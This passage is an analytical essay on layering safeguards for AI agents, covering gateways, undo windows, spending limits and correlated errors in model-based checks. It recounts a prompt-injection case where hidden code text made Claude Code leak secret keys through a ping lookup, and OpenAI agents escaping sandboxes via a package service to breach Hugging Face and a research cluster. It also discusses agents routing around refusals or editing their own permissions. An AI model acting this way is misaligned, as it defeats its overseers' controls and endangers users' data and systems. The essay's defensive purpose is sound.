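A more general way to reduce both problems is to ask only about actions that nobody can undo. If Railway keeps a deleted volume for 48 hours, it can carry out a deletion request and notify the owner without holding up the agent or the script. A request to skip that period and erase the volume immediately is a better reason to interrupt someone. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show whether the user could recover from an action, and that only actions with lasting consequences should require extra confirmation.

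The service often has to tell the person whether deleted data can be recovered, because it knows which copies it keeps and for how long. PocketOS could have answered "Permanently erase the production database, which has no recent backup?" much more easily than a question about volume 3d2c42fb.

Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of how much asking less often helps by itself. If an agent asks about 200 actions in a session, most of the prompts fall in the range where testers refused about 5% of dangerous commands. If it asks about only three, they all fall in the early range, where testers refused 17%. That is more than three times the refusal rate, but people would still approve about five out of six dangerous commands. Asking less often is therefore worthwhile mainly because each question can then be fuller.

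A refusal may not stop the agent either. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another way to proceed when a user denies permission. If the owner refuses the transfer to Maier, the agent might try to pay the same supplier by card. The runtime still has the refusal in the conversation, so it can and should treat the card payment as already refused.

An agent should also ask for confirmation before some reversible actions. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific computing jobs with coding agents, lets an agent edit files in the user's project folders without asking. It always asks before writing elsewhere in the user's home directory, even though the user could easily change most of those files back. One of those files might contain the agent's permission settings, and an agent that changed them could take its next action without asking.

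## Gateways between the runtime and the service

An agent that can edit its own permission settings can remove its own limits, which is a reason to enforce those limits somewhere it cannot reach, such as a gateway. But a gateway neither makes the request nor carries it out, so on a simple reading of the end-to-end argument, safeguards do not belong there. The gateway has only the traffic between the runtime, which has the conversation, and the service, which has the stored data.

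The end-to-end argument applies to each function separately. A gateway may be a poor place to judge whether a user wanted a volume deleted but a good place to limit how much an agent can spend.

### The case for putting the control in the network

Tran and colleagues propose that the network stop agents from leaking private data, because when an agent polices itself, "the enforcer and the constrained party are the same". They reject the slogan "keep the network dumb" but consider their proposal consistent with the 1984 end-to-end argument, since an endpoint that attackers can manipulate cannot do the job completely. They also say that attackers have repeatedly evaded defenses that rely on prompts, extra training or filters on the model.

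Their remedy comes from company networks. In Ethane, a 2007 design, a central controller decided which computers could communicate, and simple switches enforced its decisions. Such a policy is effective only if all traffic passes through the point that enforces it. From other network designs they take the rule that everything is off by default. An agent cannot send data anywhere until it receives a permission that names the destination, the type of data and the purpose. Their architecture would handle a request in these steps:

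1. A control plane, which the organisation runs out of the agents' reach, holds the rules and distributes them. It takes no part in individual decisions.
2. Each agent has a sidecar, a separate program that runs next to it and intercepts its tool calls, file access and messages.
3. The sidecar sorts requests by the type of action, the sensitivity of the data and the risk.
4. It settles clear cases with fixed rules, such as lists of permitted tools and destinations.
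5. For the rest, a context-aware engine gathers the user's intent, the current task and the agent's recent actions, and judges whether the request fits them.
6. The sidecar then allows, alters or blocks the request, or asks the user to approve it.

The last kind of check matters because what the agent should share can depend on the recipient. A user's medical details may be appropriate for a health application but not for a restaurant's booking service. A fixed rule that limits the agent to approved restaurants cannot stop it from telling one of them too much.

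Tran and colleagues call this a reference design and report no experiments, so there is no evidence yet of how many leaks it would stop or how many legitimate requests it would block. They acknowledge that an attacker could manipulate the context the agent supplies, that the sidecar cannot follow data once it leaves the organisation, and that the design covers only outgoing traffic.

The case for adding safeguards beyond a check in the runtime is strongest when an agent can run arbitrary commands, because it may be able to change the runtime's settings or start a program that bypasses the runtime.

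### Automatic encryption in the 1984 paper

Saltzer and colleagues discuss a similar case, which Tran and colleagues do not mention. They ask whether a network should encrypt everything it carries. An application that wants to keep its messages secret gains little from this and does better to encrypt them itself. If it relied on the network, it would have to trust the network with the keys, the data would be readable between the network and the receiving program, and the application would still have to check that each message was authentic.

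"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" then accepts network encryption for a different purpose, guarding against a misbehaving user or program that might deliberately send out information that should stay inside the system. The system's owner cannot expect that program to encrypt the data, but the network can encrypt whatever the program sends so that an eavesdropper cannot read it. The paper calls this "one more firewall". The mechanism can be simple, with a single key for all the computers on the network, because it does not have to distinguish one message from another.

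This passage supports the main point Tran and colleagues make. The requirement belongs to the system's owner, and the program that might violate it cannot be trusted to enforce it. A manipulated agent fits that description. The 1984 paper therefore gives no reason to reject a gateway merely because it sits between the runtime and the service.

It supports only part of their design, though. Network encryption needs no information about what a program is trying to do, and a list of permitted destinations needs little more. The context-aware engine needs information about the user's intent and the task, which the gateway can get only from an endpoint. Network encryption also would not stop a program from sending secrets to another computer that has the shared key, just as a list of approved recipients does not stop an agent from telling one of them too much. Comparing encryption by the network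 with encryption by the application, Saltzer and colleagues write that "neither mechanism can satisfy both requirements completely", which is hard to reconcile with Tran and colleagues' claim that central control leaves nothing for anyone else to do.

### Fixed limits outside the agent

In *Agent Safety is a Box* (2026), Marc Brooker argues for limiting what an agent can do, using a "strong, deterministic, exact" layer outside the agent. He argues that limits on what an agent may think are hard to guarantee and reduce its value, because people use agents to find ways around unexpected problems. In his design, the agent runs in a closed environment whose only opening is a gateway that enforces the rules. If a rule allows one refund per order, up to the purchase price, the company can calculate the most it could lose on refunds, whatever text the agent reads.

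Brooker is an engineer working on agent safety and policy at Amazon Web Services (AWS), and uses the post to promote AWS products that do this. The reasoning does not depend on those products, and it also applies without an attacker, as at PocketOS. In *Music To Build Agents By* (2026), Brooker writes that customers worry about manipulation and hallucination, but that the most common problem is an agent that keeps working on a task when it should stop. Brooker compares this to Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom fetches water until the house floods.

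An exact limit gives certainty only about what it measures. Brooker's sample rule lets an agent issue any refund below $500. The rule applies to each request separately, so ten refunds of $499 would all pass and cost the company $4,990. A stricter rule of one refund per order would prevent that, but it would also block a refund for a second broken lamp in the same order. To enforce the stricter rule, the gateway also needs the purchase price and refund history, which are in the shop's records and not in the agent's request.

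### A $500 budget at three vendors

A gateway is most useful for limits that span several services. Suppose a company gives an agent $500 to furnish a meeting room. The agent tries to buy chairs for $220 from one vendor, a projector for $190 from another and a whiteboard for $160 from a third. The total is $570, but each vendor sees a single purchase well below $500. The company could limit the agent in three ways:

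| Limit | Purchases that go through | Amount spent | Most the agent could spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 at each vendor | All three | $570 | $1,500 |
| $166 at each vendor | Whiteboard | $160 | $498 |
| $500 in total, counted by a gateway | Chairs and projector | $410 | $500 |

Dividing the budget between the vendors keeps the total below $500 but blocks the chairs and the projector, which the company was willing to pay for. The gateway adds their prices, $220 and $190, to get $410, and refuses the whiteboard because it would bring the total to $570. The agent can still spend the remaining $90 with any vendor.

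This works only if the gateway sets aside the money for each purchase as the request arrives, because agents often send several calls at once. The gateway then refuses the third request. If it counts a purchase only after the vendor confirms it, all three requests may arrive while the total is still zero, and the company spends $570. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes the same problem with three simultaneous transfers of $2,000 and a cap of $5,000. In Dogwood, a language for rules that take an agent's earlier actions into account, the safe and unsafe versions of this rule differ by one word.

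*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 incidents in which agents overran a budget for AI usage, and also tests the timing problem. Several agents drawing on one budget without coordination exceeded it in all 30 trials, while agents using a properly locked counter stayed within it in all 30. Khan also notes that a customer's own code cannot bypass a cap set by an AI provider, but that such a cap cannot cover several providers.

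If the order for the chairs times out, the gateway has to keep the $220 reserved until the vendor reports whether it accepted the order. Releasing the money too early could let the agent overspend, and never releasing it would leave only $280 for everything else. A vendor may also add a delivery charge that was not in the request, so the gateway's total is an estimate until someone compares it with what the vendors charged.

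A gateway also has to determine which purchases count toward the same limit. AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that its gateway keeps a separate history for each session and that the caller supplies the session's identifier. A new session starts a new count, so an agent with a $500 limit per session could spend $1,000 across two sessions. The runtime should therefore assign the identifier, so that the model cannot reset the count by choosing a new one. A rule can cover at most 24 hours. A limit of $500 a day would allow about $15,000 in a month, so this feature alone cannot enforce a monthly budget.

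If the company runs several agents, a sidecar next to each one counts only that agent's purchases. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests letting sidecars enforce local rules and forward calls to a central gateway, which enforces shared rules such as budgets. A central gateway is simpler to run and audit, but it may slow down every agent, and if it fails, they all stop working.

PayPal's experience suggests that the delay can be small. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan et al., 2026) describes the gateway through which more than 12,000 PayPal developers use over 100 AI models. In a benchmark with a simulated vendor, the gateway added a median of 4 milliseconds to a request. It also checks budgets across vendors. When each application dealt with vendors directly, costs built up separately for each vendor and access key, and nobody could set a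 budget for a whole department. If the gateway's access control fails, it rejects requests. PayPal introduces new budgets in a trial mode that only records what they would have blocked, since a faulty budget could otherwise cut off the whole company.

This is good evidence that a shared limit can work at scale, but it concerns payments for AI models, not purchases by agents. Purchases are in one way easier to limit, because an item such as a chair usually has a price before anyone orders it, whereas PayPal's gateway can calculate the cost of a model call only after the response.

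For purchases, the company could also put $500 on a prepaid card. The card issuer would enforce the total even for orders that bypass the gateway, as long as the agent has no other way to pay. But a limit such as "delete at most five storage volumes today across three cloud hosts" has no equivalent of a card issuer, so a gateway may be the only place to count deletions across all three hosts.

### Traffic that bypasses the gateway

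Because a gateway can limit only the calls that pass through it, Brooker's design depends on ordinary network controls that stop the agent from sending data anywhere else. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes how to set these up for agents on Kubernetes, a system for running programs on a cluster of computers. The network blocks all traffic in and out by default, but lets the agent look up network addresses, reach the gateway and contact a short list of named hosts, usually just the one that runs the model. Separate tool servers behind the gateway hold the credentials for changing the cluster, so the agent never has them.

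Either measure could have prevented the PocketOS deletion. But a programmer's computer is much harder to close off than a cluster, because a coding agent may need to download software packages, read documentation and test connections, and each exception gives it another possible way out.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) gives two examples of such exceptions. In one, hidden text in a code file instructed Claude Code to read secret keys and then run "ping", a command that tests whether another computer is reachable. Claude Code asked for approval before running many other network commands but not this one. Ping looks up a computer's address before contacting it, and the keys left the machine as part of the name it looked up. A gateway that inspects only tool calls to web services would have missed that lookup.

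The other example involved no attacker. During internal training and evaluation at OpenAI, with some safeguards disabled, agents reached a shared service for downloading software packages. They had it send requests to the internet for them and used it to communicate with agents in other sandboxes. They then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. OpenAI had blocked direct connections, but the agents could still connect through the package service. The paper concludes that the controls were incomplete, not that containing capable agents is impossible, though it acknowledges that complete containment is difficult when it depends on large, general-purpose services like this one.

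Some harmful actions produce no network traffic. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* points out that a gateway cannot enforce rules on what an agent does inside the environment where it runs code. If the agent deletes the only copy of a file there, no call passes through the gateway.

### What the gateway can tell from a call

Even a call that passes through a gateway may reveal little. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) explains that the proxies many companies already use make decisions based on fixed fields in a request's header, while the important details of an AI request are often in its body. A gateway built for agents can read the tool's name and arguments. In the PocketOS deletion, such a gateway would have had the same request as Railway, but not Railway's records or the conversation about staging.

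The organisation can give the gateway some of the information it lacks. The runtime could forward the conversation, though a compromised runtime could alter it. The gateway could query Railway about the volume before passing on the call, but the volume might change between the response and the deletion. Even with both steps, the gateway's decision can be no better than the information it gets from the two endpoints.

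A model in the gateway can interpret this material, but it will make mistakes. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes such checks as "probabilistic policy enforcement rather than absolute assurance". The gateway can enforce a rule with the exactness that Brooker values only if it can apply the rule using just the call and its own history. For example, it can exactly enforce a rule that holds every volumeDelete call for human approval, but not one that allows only the deletions a user wanted.

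### The same effect through another interface

People and programs can often make the same change in several ways, such as deleting a storage volume by clicking a button, typing a command or calling an API. A gateway rule that matches volumeDelete doesn't cover a click in a browser, so an agent that can operate a browser may use the button after the gateway refuses the call. The rule would also miss a DROP SCHEMA command sent straight to the database, which could delete the same customer data.

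Zhu and Wang designed a protocol for this problem. It works in five steps:

1. The organisation starts from each place where a change becomes permanent and works backwards, listing every route to it through graphical screens, commands, APIs, scripts and servers that use the Model Context Protocol.
2. Software checks that every listed route passes through a common checkpoint. If it removes the checkpoint from a map of the routes, no request should be able to reach the stored data.
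3. The system translates each request into a standard description of its effect, including the person, the operation, the object and the recipient. One policy can then cover all the interfaces.
4. If the policy allows the effect, the system issues a ticket that is valid for one route and for the current state of the record.
5. Software next to the stored data repeats the checks, makes the change and returns a receipt. The ticket works only once.

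If an agent gets a ticket for the graphical interface and presents it on the command line, the system cancels the ticket and the agent has to apply again. This is because the two routes may fill in missing details differently, even when the action seems the same. For example, a command might make a shared document public by default, while the graphical interface would keep it private.

Zhu and Wang tested the protocol on 12 kinds of change, each available through five interfaces, which gave 60 routes. They wrote 1,732 scenarios and compared the full protocol with versions that kept only some of its checks:

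| Checks | Scenarios decided correctly |
|---|---|
| A guard on one interface | 576 (33.3%) |
| One policy shared by all interfaces | 1,440 (83.1%) |
| The full protocol | 1,732 (100%) |

The shared policy failed in 292 scenarios. In 96, the agent moved a ticket to another route, and in another 96 the record changed after approval. In the remaining 100, the agent combined two permitted actions into a forbidden one, for example by reading a confidential document through one interface and sending its contents to an outsider through another.

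Zhu and Wang wrote both the protocol and the artificial scenarios, so the perfect score shows that the software follows its own rules, and the 33.3% depends on how many scenarios of each type they included. Neither percentage estimates how well the designs would work in practice. They have also kept the software and test data private, so others cannot try new cases. The breakdown of the failures is more useful because it shows three problems that remain even when every interface applies the same policy.

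The protocol also cannot protect a route that nobody listed. Zhu and Wang recommend either replacing general shell access with a limited set of defined operations or excluding it from the system's guarantees. The command that deleted PocketOS's database was an ordinary shell command, so the protocol could have covered it only if shell access had first been restricted this way.

Zhu and Wang's design also makes the decisive check next to the stored data, at the moment of the change, rather than in the gateway. They cite the 1984 end-to-end paper for the principle that correctness needs evidence from the endpoints. A company can build such a check into its own systems, but only Railway can build one for a volume it hosts.

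## Why partial safeguards count for more when an action cannot be retried

Classifiers, gateways, approval prompts and undo windows all let some harmful actions through. "End-to-End Arguments in System Design" (1984) argues that a partial safeguard in a lower layer can save time but cannot make the outcome more correct, because correctness depends on the endpoint's final check. This holds for file transfer because the final check almost never misses an error and the program can repeat a failed attempt. Many agent actions have no check that reliable and cannot be retried.

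### Repeating an attempt until it passes

Suppose that each attempt at a transfer goes wrong with probability *p*, and that the final check misses a bad result with probability *m*. The check accepts every good result, and the program repeats every attempt that the check rejects. A single attempt can end in three ways:

- The file is good and the check accepts it, with probability 1 − *p*.
- The file is bad and the check accepts it, with probability *pm*.
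- The file is bad and the check rejects it, with probability *p*(1 − *m*), so the program starts again.

Only an acceptance ends the transfer. The chance that the accepted file is bad is therefore

*pm* / (1 − *p* + *pm*).

Butler Lampson's *Hints for Computer System Design* (1983) suggests a checksum of about 64 bits. If damage scrambles the data at random, *m* is then 1 in 2^64. On the network that loses one packet in 100, *p* for a 1,000-packet file is 0.99996, yet the chance of accepting a bad file is only about one in 800 trillion. A better network would avoid an enormous number of retries but make practically no difference to whether the file is right.

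With a 16-bit checksum, the same formula gives 26%. So even in file transfer, lower layers affect correctness as well as performance unless the final check is strong enough. Lampson lists the need for "a cheap test for success" as one of two problems with the end-to-end strategy. The other is slow performance that may appear only under heavy load. Retries also have to be practical. At Cambridge, people routinely copied a whole 58-megabyte disk pack with only a final check, because they seldom had to repeat the 20 minutes of work.

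### One check before a final action

Reading back the result of a payment cannot stop the payment, so the decisive check has to come before it. If a proposed action is harmful with probability *p*, and the check misses a harmful action with probability *m*, then harm occurs with probability *pm*. For example, if two in every 1,000 proposed actions are harmful (*p* = 0.002) and the check misses one in ten of those (*m* = 0.1), two in every 10,000 proposed actions do harm. Anything that halves *p*, such as clearer instructions, halves that rate. So when an action cannot be retried, a partial safeguard in another layer affects the outcome as well as the speed.

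With the same *p* and *m*, the retry formula also gives almost exactly two in 10,000, so the lack of a retry does not cause this by itself. The two cases differ in how small a designer can make *m*. A file transfer program can inspect the finished copy because a bad copy does no harm until someone uses it. A check before a final action has to predict the effect, which is harder. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, a guardrail based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised only 48% of unsafe actions, so *m* was 0.52. Another model did considerably better, but neither it nor the Claude Code classifier in Anthropic's tests came close to matching a checksum.

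Some final actions can be checked almost perfectly beforehand. Lampson advises programmers to verify any saved information that might be wrong "before taking any unrecoverable action". The Alto, an early personal computer, labelled each disk sector with the file and page it belonged to, and its file system compared the label before overwriting the sector. With idempotency keys and version tags, a service similarly compares a request with an exact record. For those functions *m* can be tiny even though the action is final, so the 1984 reasoning still largely applies. It fails mainly for functions that need judgement, such as deciding whether a deletion is what the user asked for.

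A blocked agent may also try again, which increases the chance of harm. Suppose an agent misunderstands its task and nine in ten of the actions it proposes are harmful. If it gives up after one refusal, the chance of harm is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. If it keeps proposing actions until one passes, the chance is 47% by the retry formula. Stopping after three refusals, as Claude Code does, would reduce this to 22%.

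Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced*, proves that a check's error rates, measured on a fixed list of actions, do not determine how much harm it will prevent in use. Two agents can behave identically without the check, and the check can have the same error rates on both, yet after a refusal one agent stops while the other proposes a new violation.

### What an undo window restores

With an undo window, people can again rely on checking the actual result after the action, which is more accurate than checking beforehand. If someone finds that the agent deleted the wrong volume, the service can restore it and the agent can start over, much as a file transfer program does.

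Let *u* be the share of mistakes that nobody notices before the window closes. The chance of permanent harm is then *pmu*. With a 48-hour window and an average discovery time of 12 hours, *u* was about 2%, which would reduce the rate of permanent harm from two in 10,000 actions to four in a million. With an average discovery time of 72 hours, *u* was about 51%, and roughly one action in 10,000 would still do permanent harm.

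This calculation assumes that people notice mistakes that pass the check as quickly as other mistakes. They probably take longer, because an action that a classifier passes as ordinary may also look ordinary to the owner afterwards. The recovery window also has to cover the kind of loss that occurred, and Railway's did not when a command dropped a schema. Recovery also can't undo the disruption that came before it, or take back an email that someone has read. The window therefore only partly restores the conditions of file transfer, and reducing *p* still reduces the harm.

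### Two checks on the same action

Suppose the runtime and the service each check an action, and either can block it. Each check misses 10% of harmful actions. If their errors are independent, 1% of harmful actions get past both. If the service misses half of what the runtime missed, 5% do. The share could be anywhere from zero to 10%, depending on how the errors overlap. Ray gives limits of this kind for any number of checks.

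A second check also adds false alarms. If each check wrongly blocks 1% of good actions, independently of the other, the two together wrongly block 1.99%. The table applies these illustrative rates to 10,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful.

| Checks | Harmful actions that go through | Good actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 |
| One | 2 | 100 |
| Two, where the second misses half of what the first missed | 1 | 199 |
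| Two with independent errors | 0.2 | 199 |

The second check blocks about 99 more good actions. If the two checks' errors are independent, it also prevents 1.8 harmful actions, which works out to about 55 extra false alarms for each harm prevented. If their errors overlap, there are about 99 extra false alarms for each harm prevented. A company might accept either rate for deletions of production databases but not for routine file edits.

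Real checks can have much higher false alarm rates. Ray ran a small agent on 949 tasks in which an attacker had planted instructions. A check based on a 3-billion-parameter model reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls. The share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25% to 18%.

### Do model-based checks make the same mistakes?

The value of a second check depends on how far its errors overlap with the first's. Researchers have measured this for AI models that act as judges. They usually report a correlation, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. If two checks each miss a share *m* of harmful actions and their misses have correlation *ρ*, both miss

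*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*).

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 cases. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time. But their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, whereas a vote among three equally accurate, independent judges would have been right about 98% of the time.

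*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right about 91% of the time. The panel provided about as much information as two independent votes, and at the measured correlation, adding more similar judges could not raise that above about 2.6 votes.

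The table shows what these correlations would imply for two checks that each miss 10% of harmful actions.

| Judges compared | Average correlation of errors | Both would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judges | 0 | 1.0% |
| A leading commercial model and a small open-weight model, in Hossain and colleagues | 0.07 | 1.6% |
| Nine models from seven developers, in Kohli | 0.39 | 4.5% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok, in Hossain and colleagues | 0.56 | 6.0% |

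The last column is only a rough guide, because neither study tested checks on agents' actions. The 1.6% figure is also too optimistic, because the small models in that comparison were wrong about a third of the time. Pairing one with a leading model made the errors less correlated but added many more of them. Still, for capable models, 5% is a more realistic assumption than 1%.

Choosing models from different developers may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors, but so did models that were individually more accurate. Among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, the correlation was about 0.4 both within and between developers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of AI judge. Some of the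 overlap may come from ambiguous instructions or disputed answers, which would mislead any judge. Mittal expects agents that share training data and prompts to share errors too, and concludes that "voting buys little".

A second check helps more if it has different information than if it only uses a different model. Ray proves that combining judges that share the same information cannot beat the best trade-off between misses and false alarms that this information allows. In one experiment with 123 tool calls, Ray varied only whether the instruction behind each call came from the user or from untrusted text. A judge that sees only the call has to guess which version it is judging, as with the two identical deletion calls. When given the source of the instruction, a 7-billion-parameter model rated the unauthorised version as riskier in 97% of pairs, but a 3-billion-parameter model did so in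 only 56%.

This favours putting one check in the runtime and another in the service over putting two models in the runtime. A runtime may wrongly treat "clean up the old ones" as permission to delete a volume, while the service can detect that the volume holds production data with no recent backup. The service's check does not depend on that instruction, so it is more likely to catch the mistake. However, none of these studies measured this combination.

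### Work and burdens that a second check adds

Checks in two places cost more to build and run, and each one delays the action. A safeguard at the service also affects callers that don't need it, such as a tested script that already has its own checks.

Saltzer and colleagues mention one remedy from Lampson's work on operating systems, which is to let every application replace a function provided by a lower layer with its own version. This works well for error correction in a network because an application that opts out endangers mainly its own data. It is risky for a safeguard against agents because an agent with the caller's credentials could also opt out, unless opting out requires a separate permission.

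### When each side relies on the other

A second safeguard can also weaken the first, because the people responsible for one may take less care when they know about the other. The M.I.T. programmers, for example, took less care because they trusted the network's checksum.

The economist Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* analyses the incentive with a model in which each party pays for its own effort but everyone benefits from a reliable system. If reliability depends on the sum of the efforts, or on the greatest one, only the party with the most to gain relative to its costs does any work. If one party moves first and the other can observe its choice, reliability stays the same or falls, since the first may do nothing and leave the work to the second. By this logic, a runtime maker has less reason to build a careful check once a host keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours. The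 model is deliberately simple and leaves out reputation, for instance. Varian also shows that suitable liability rules can restore the incentive to work on reliability.

The effect is weaker in experiments with people. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in*, had 42 people search images of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, and the other half checked boards that a robot had supposedly already marked. The marks covered 91 of the 96 defects. Of the five defects the robot missed, people working alone found 4.2 on average, and people checking after the robot found 3.3. Both groups searched almost all of each board, so the second group had apparently paid less attention.

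The people who relaxed still helped a lot. They missed 34% of those five defects, about twice the rate of people working alone, but the robot and the person together missed only about 1.8% of all the defects, compared with 5.2% for the robot alone.

*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reports a similar task with simulated X-ray images. Second inspectors who could see the first inspector's marks spent less time on each image than first inspectors (7.0 seconds versus 8.9), but not significantly less than people who worked alone. In the part of the test where the marks were missing, pairs found 67% of the targets and lone inspectors found 36%. When second inspectors could not see any marks, Cymek found no sign that anyone reduced their effort, and pairs again did much better than lone inspectors. Pairs also raised more false alarms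 in both experiments, as expected when checks are combined.

Results from hospitals are less encouraging. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes a classic comparison that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines after a single check and 2.12 after a double check. If the conditions were otherwise alike, the second check missed about 70% of the errors that had passed the first. The article also cites a review that found too little evidence to say whether double-checking works. One reason may be that a signed record of a double check does not prove that two people checked independently. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* notes that practice ranges from separate verification to one nurse confirming what the other has already said.

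*The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004) warns that adding guards at nuclear sites could make the sites less secure. Guards may leave the work to one another, managers may take more risks because they feel protected, and one of the new guards may help an attacker. A simulation based on these ideas in *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) supported two of the three mechanisms. The software equivalent of the disloyal guard is a safeguard that creates a new way to fail, such as a gateway that stores the credentials for every service and exposes them all if an attacker breaks in.

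Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that such effects are a reason to plan carefully, not proof that more guards do harm. In Sagan's example, one guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so protection falls to zero with six guards. Bunn instead assumed that each added guard lowers effectiveness by 15% of its current value, and the collapse disappeared. Nobody had data to show which version was right. The versions differ little for two guards, who stop 84% of attacks in Sagan's and 87% in Bunn's, compared with 75% for one guard. Bunn adds that a larger force can protect itself against a disloyal member by having two people present for critical tasks, as is routine in handling nuclear weapons.

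Similar arithmetic suggests how much less careful each of two software checks could be than a single check. If the single check misses a share *m* of harmful actions, two checks with equal miss rates and independent errors will together miss fewer as long as each misses less than √*m*. If the single check misses 10%, each of the two could miss up to about 32%, roughly three times as much, before the pair became worse. Overlapping errors lower this limit. If the second check missed half of the harmful actions that the first missed, each could miss no more than 20%.

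An automatic safeguard also stays just as strict when another is added. A 48-hour window lasts 48 hours whether or not the runtime has a classifier. But people become less careful when deciding what to build, which warnings to read and whether to keep their own backup, especially when they think another safeguard covers more than it does.

Bunn recommends using mock attacks to measure the effect of extra guards, and a company could test its software checks similarly. It could send the same harmful test requests to copies of the runtime's and the service's checks and count how many requests both miss. Real incidents would accumulate too slowly to measure this, because at the illustrative rates above, with independent errors, both checks would miss a harmful action only once in 50,000 proposed actions.
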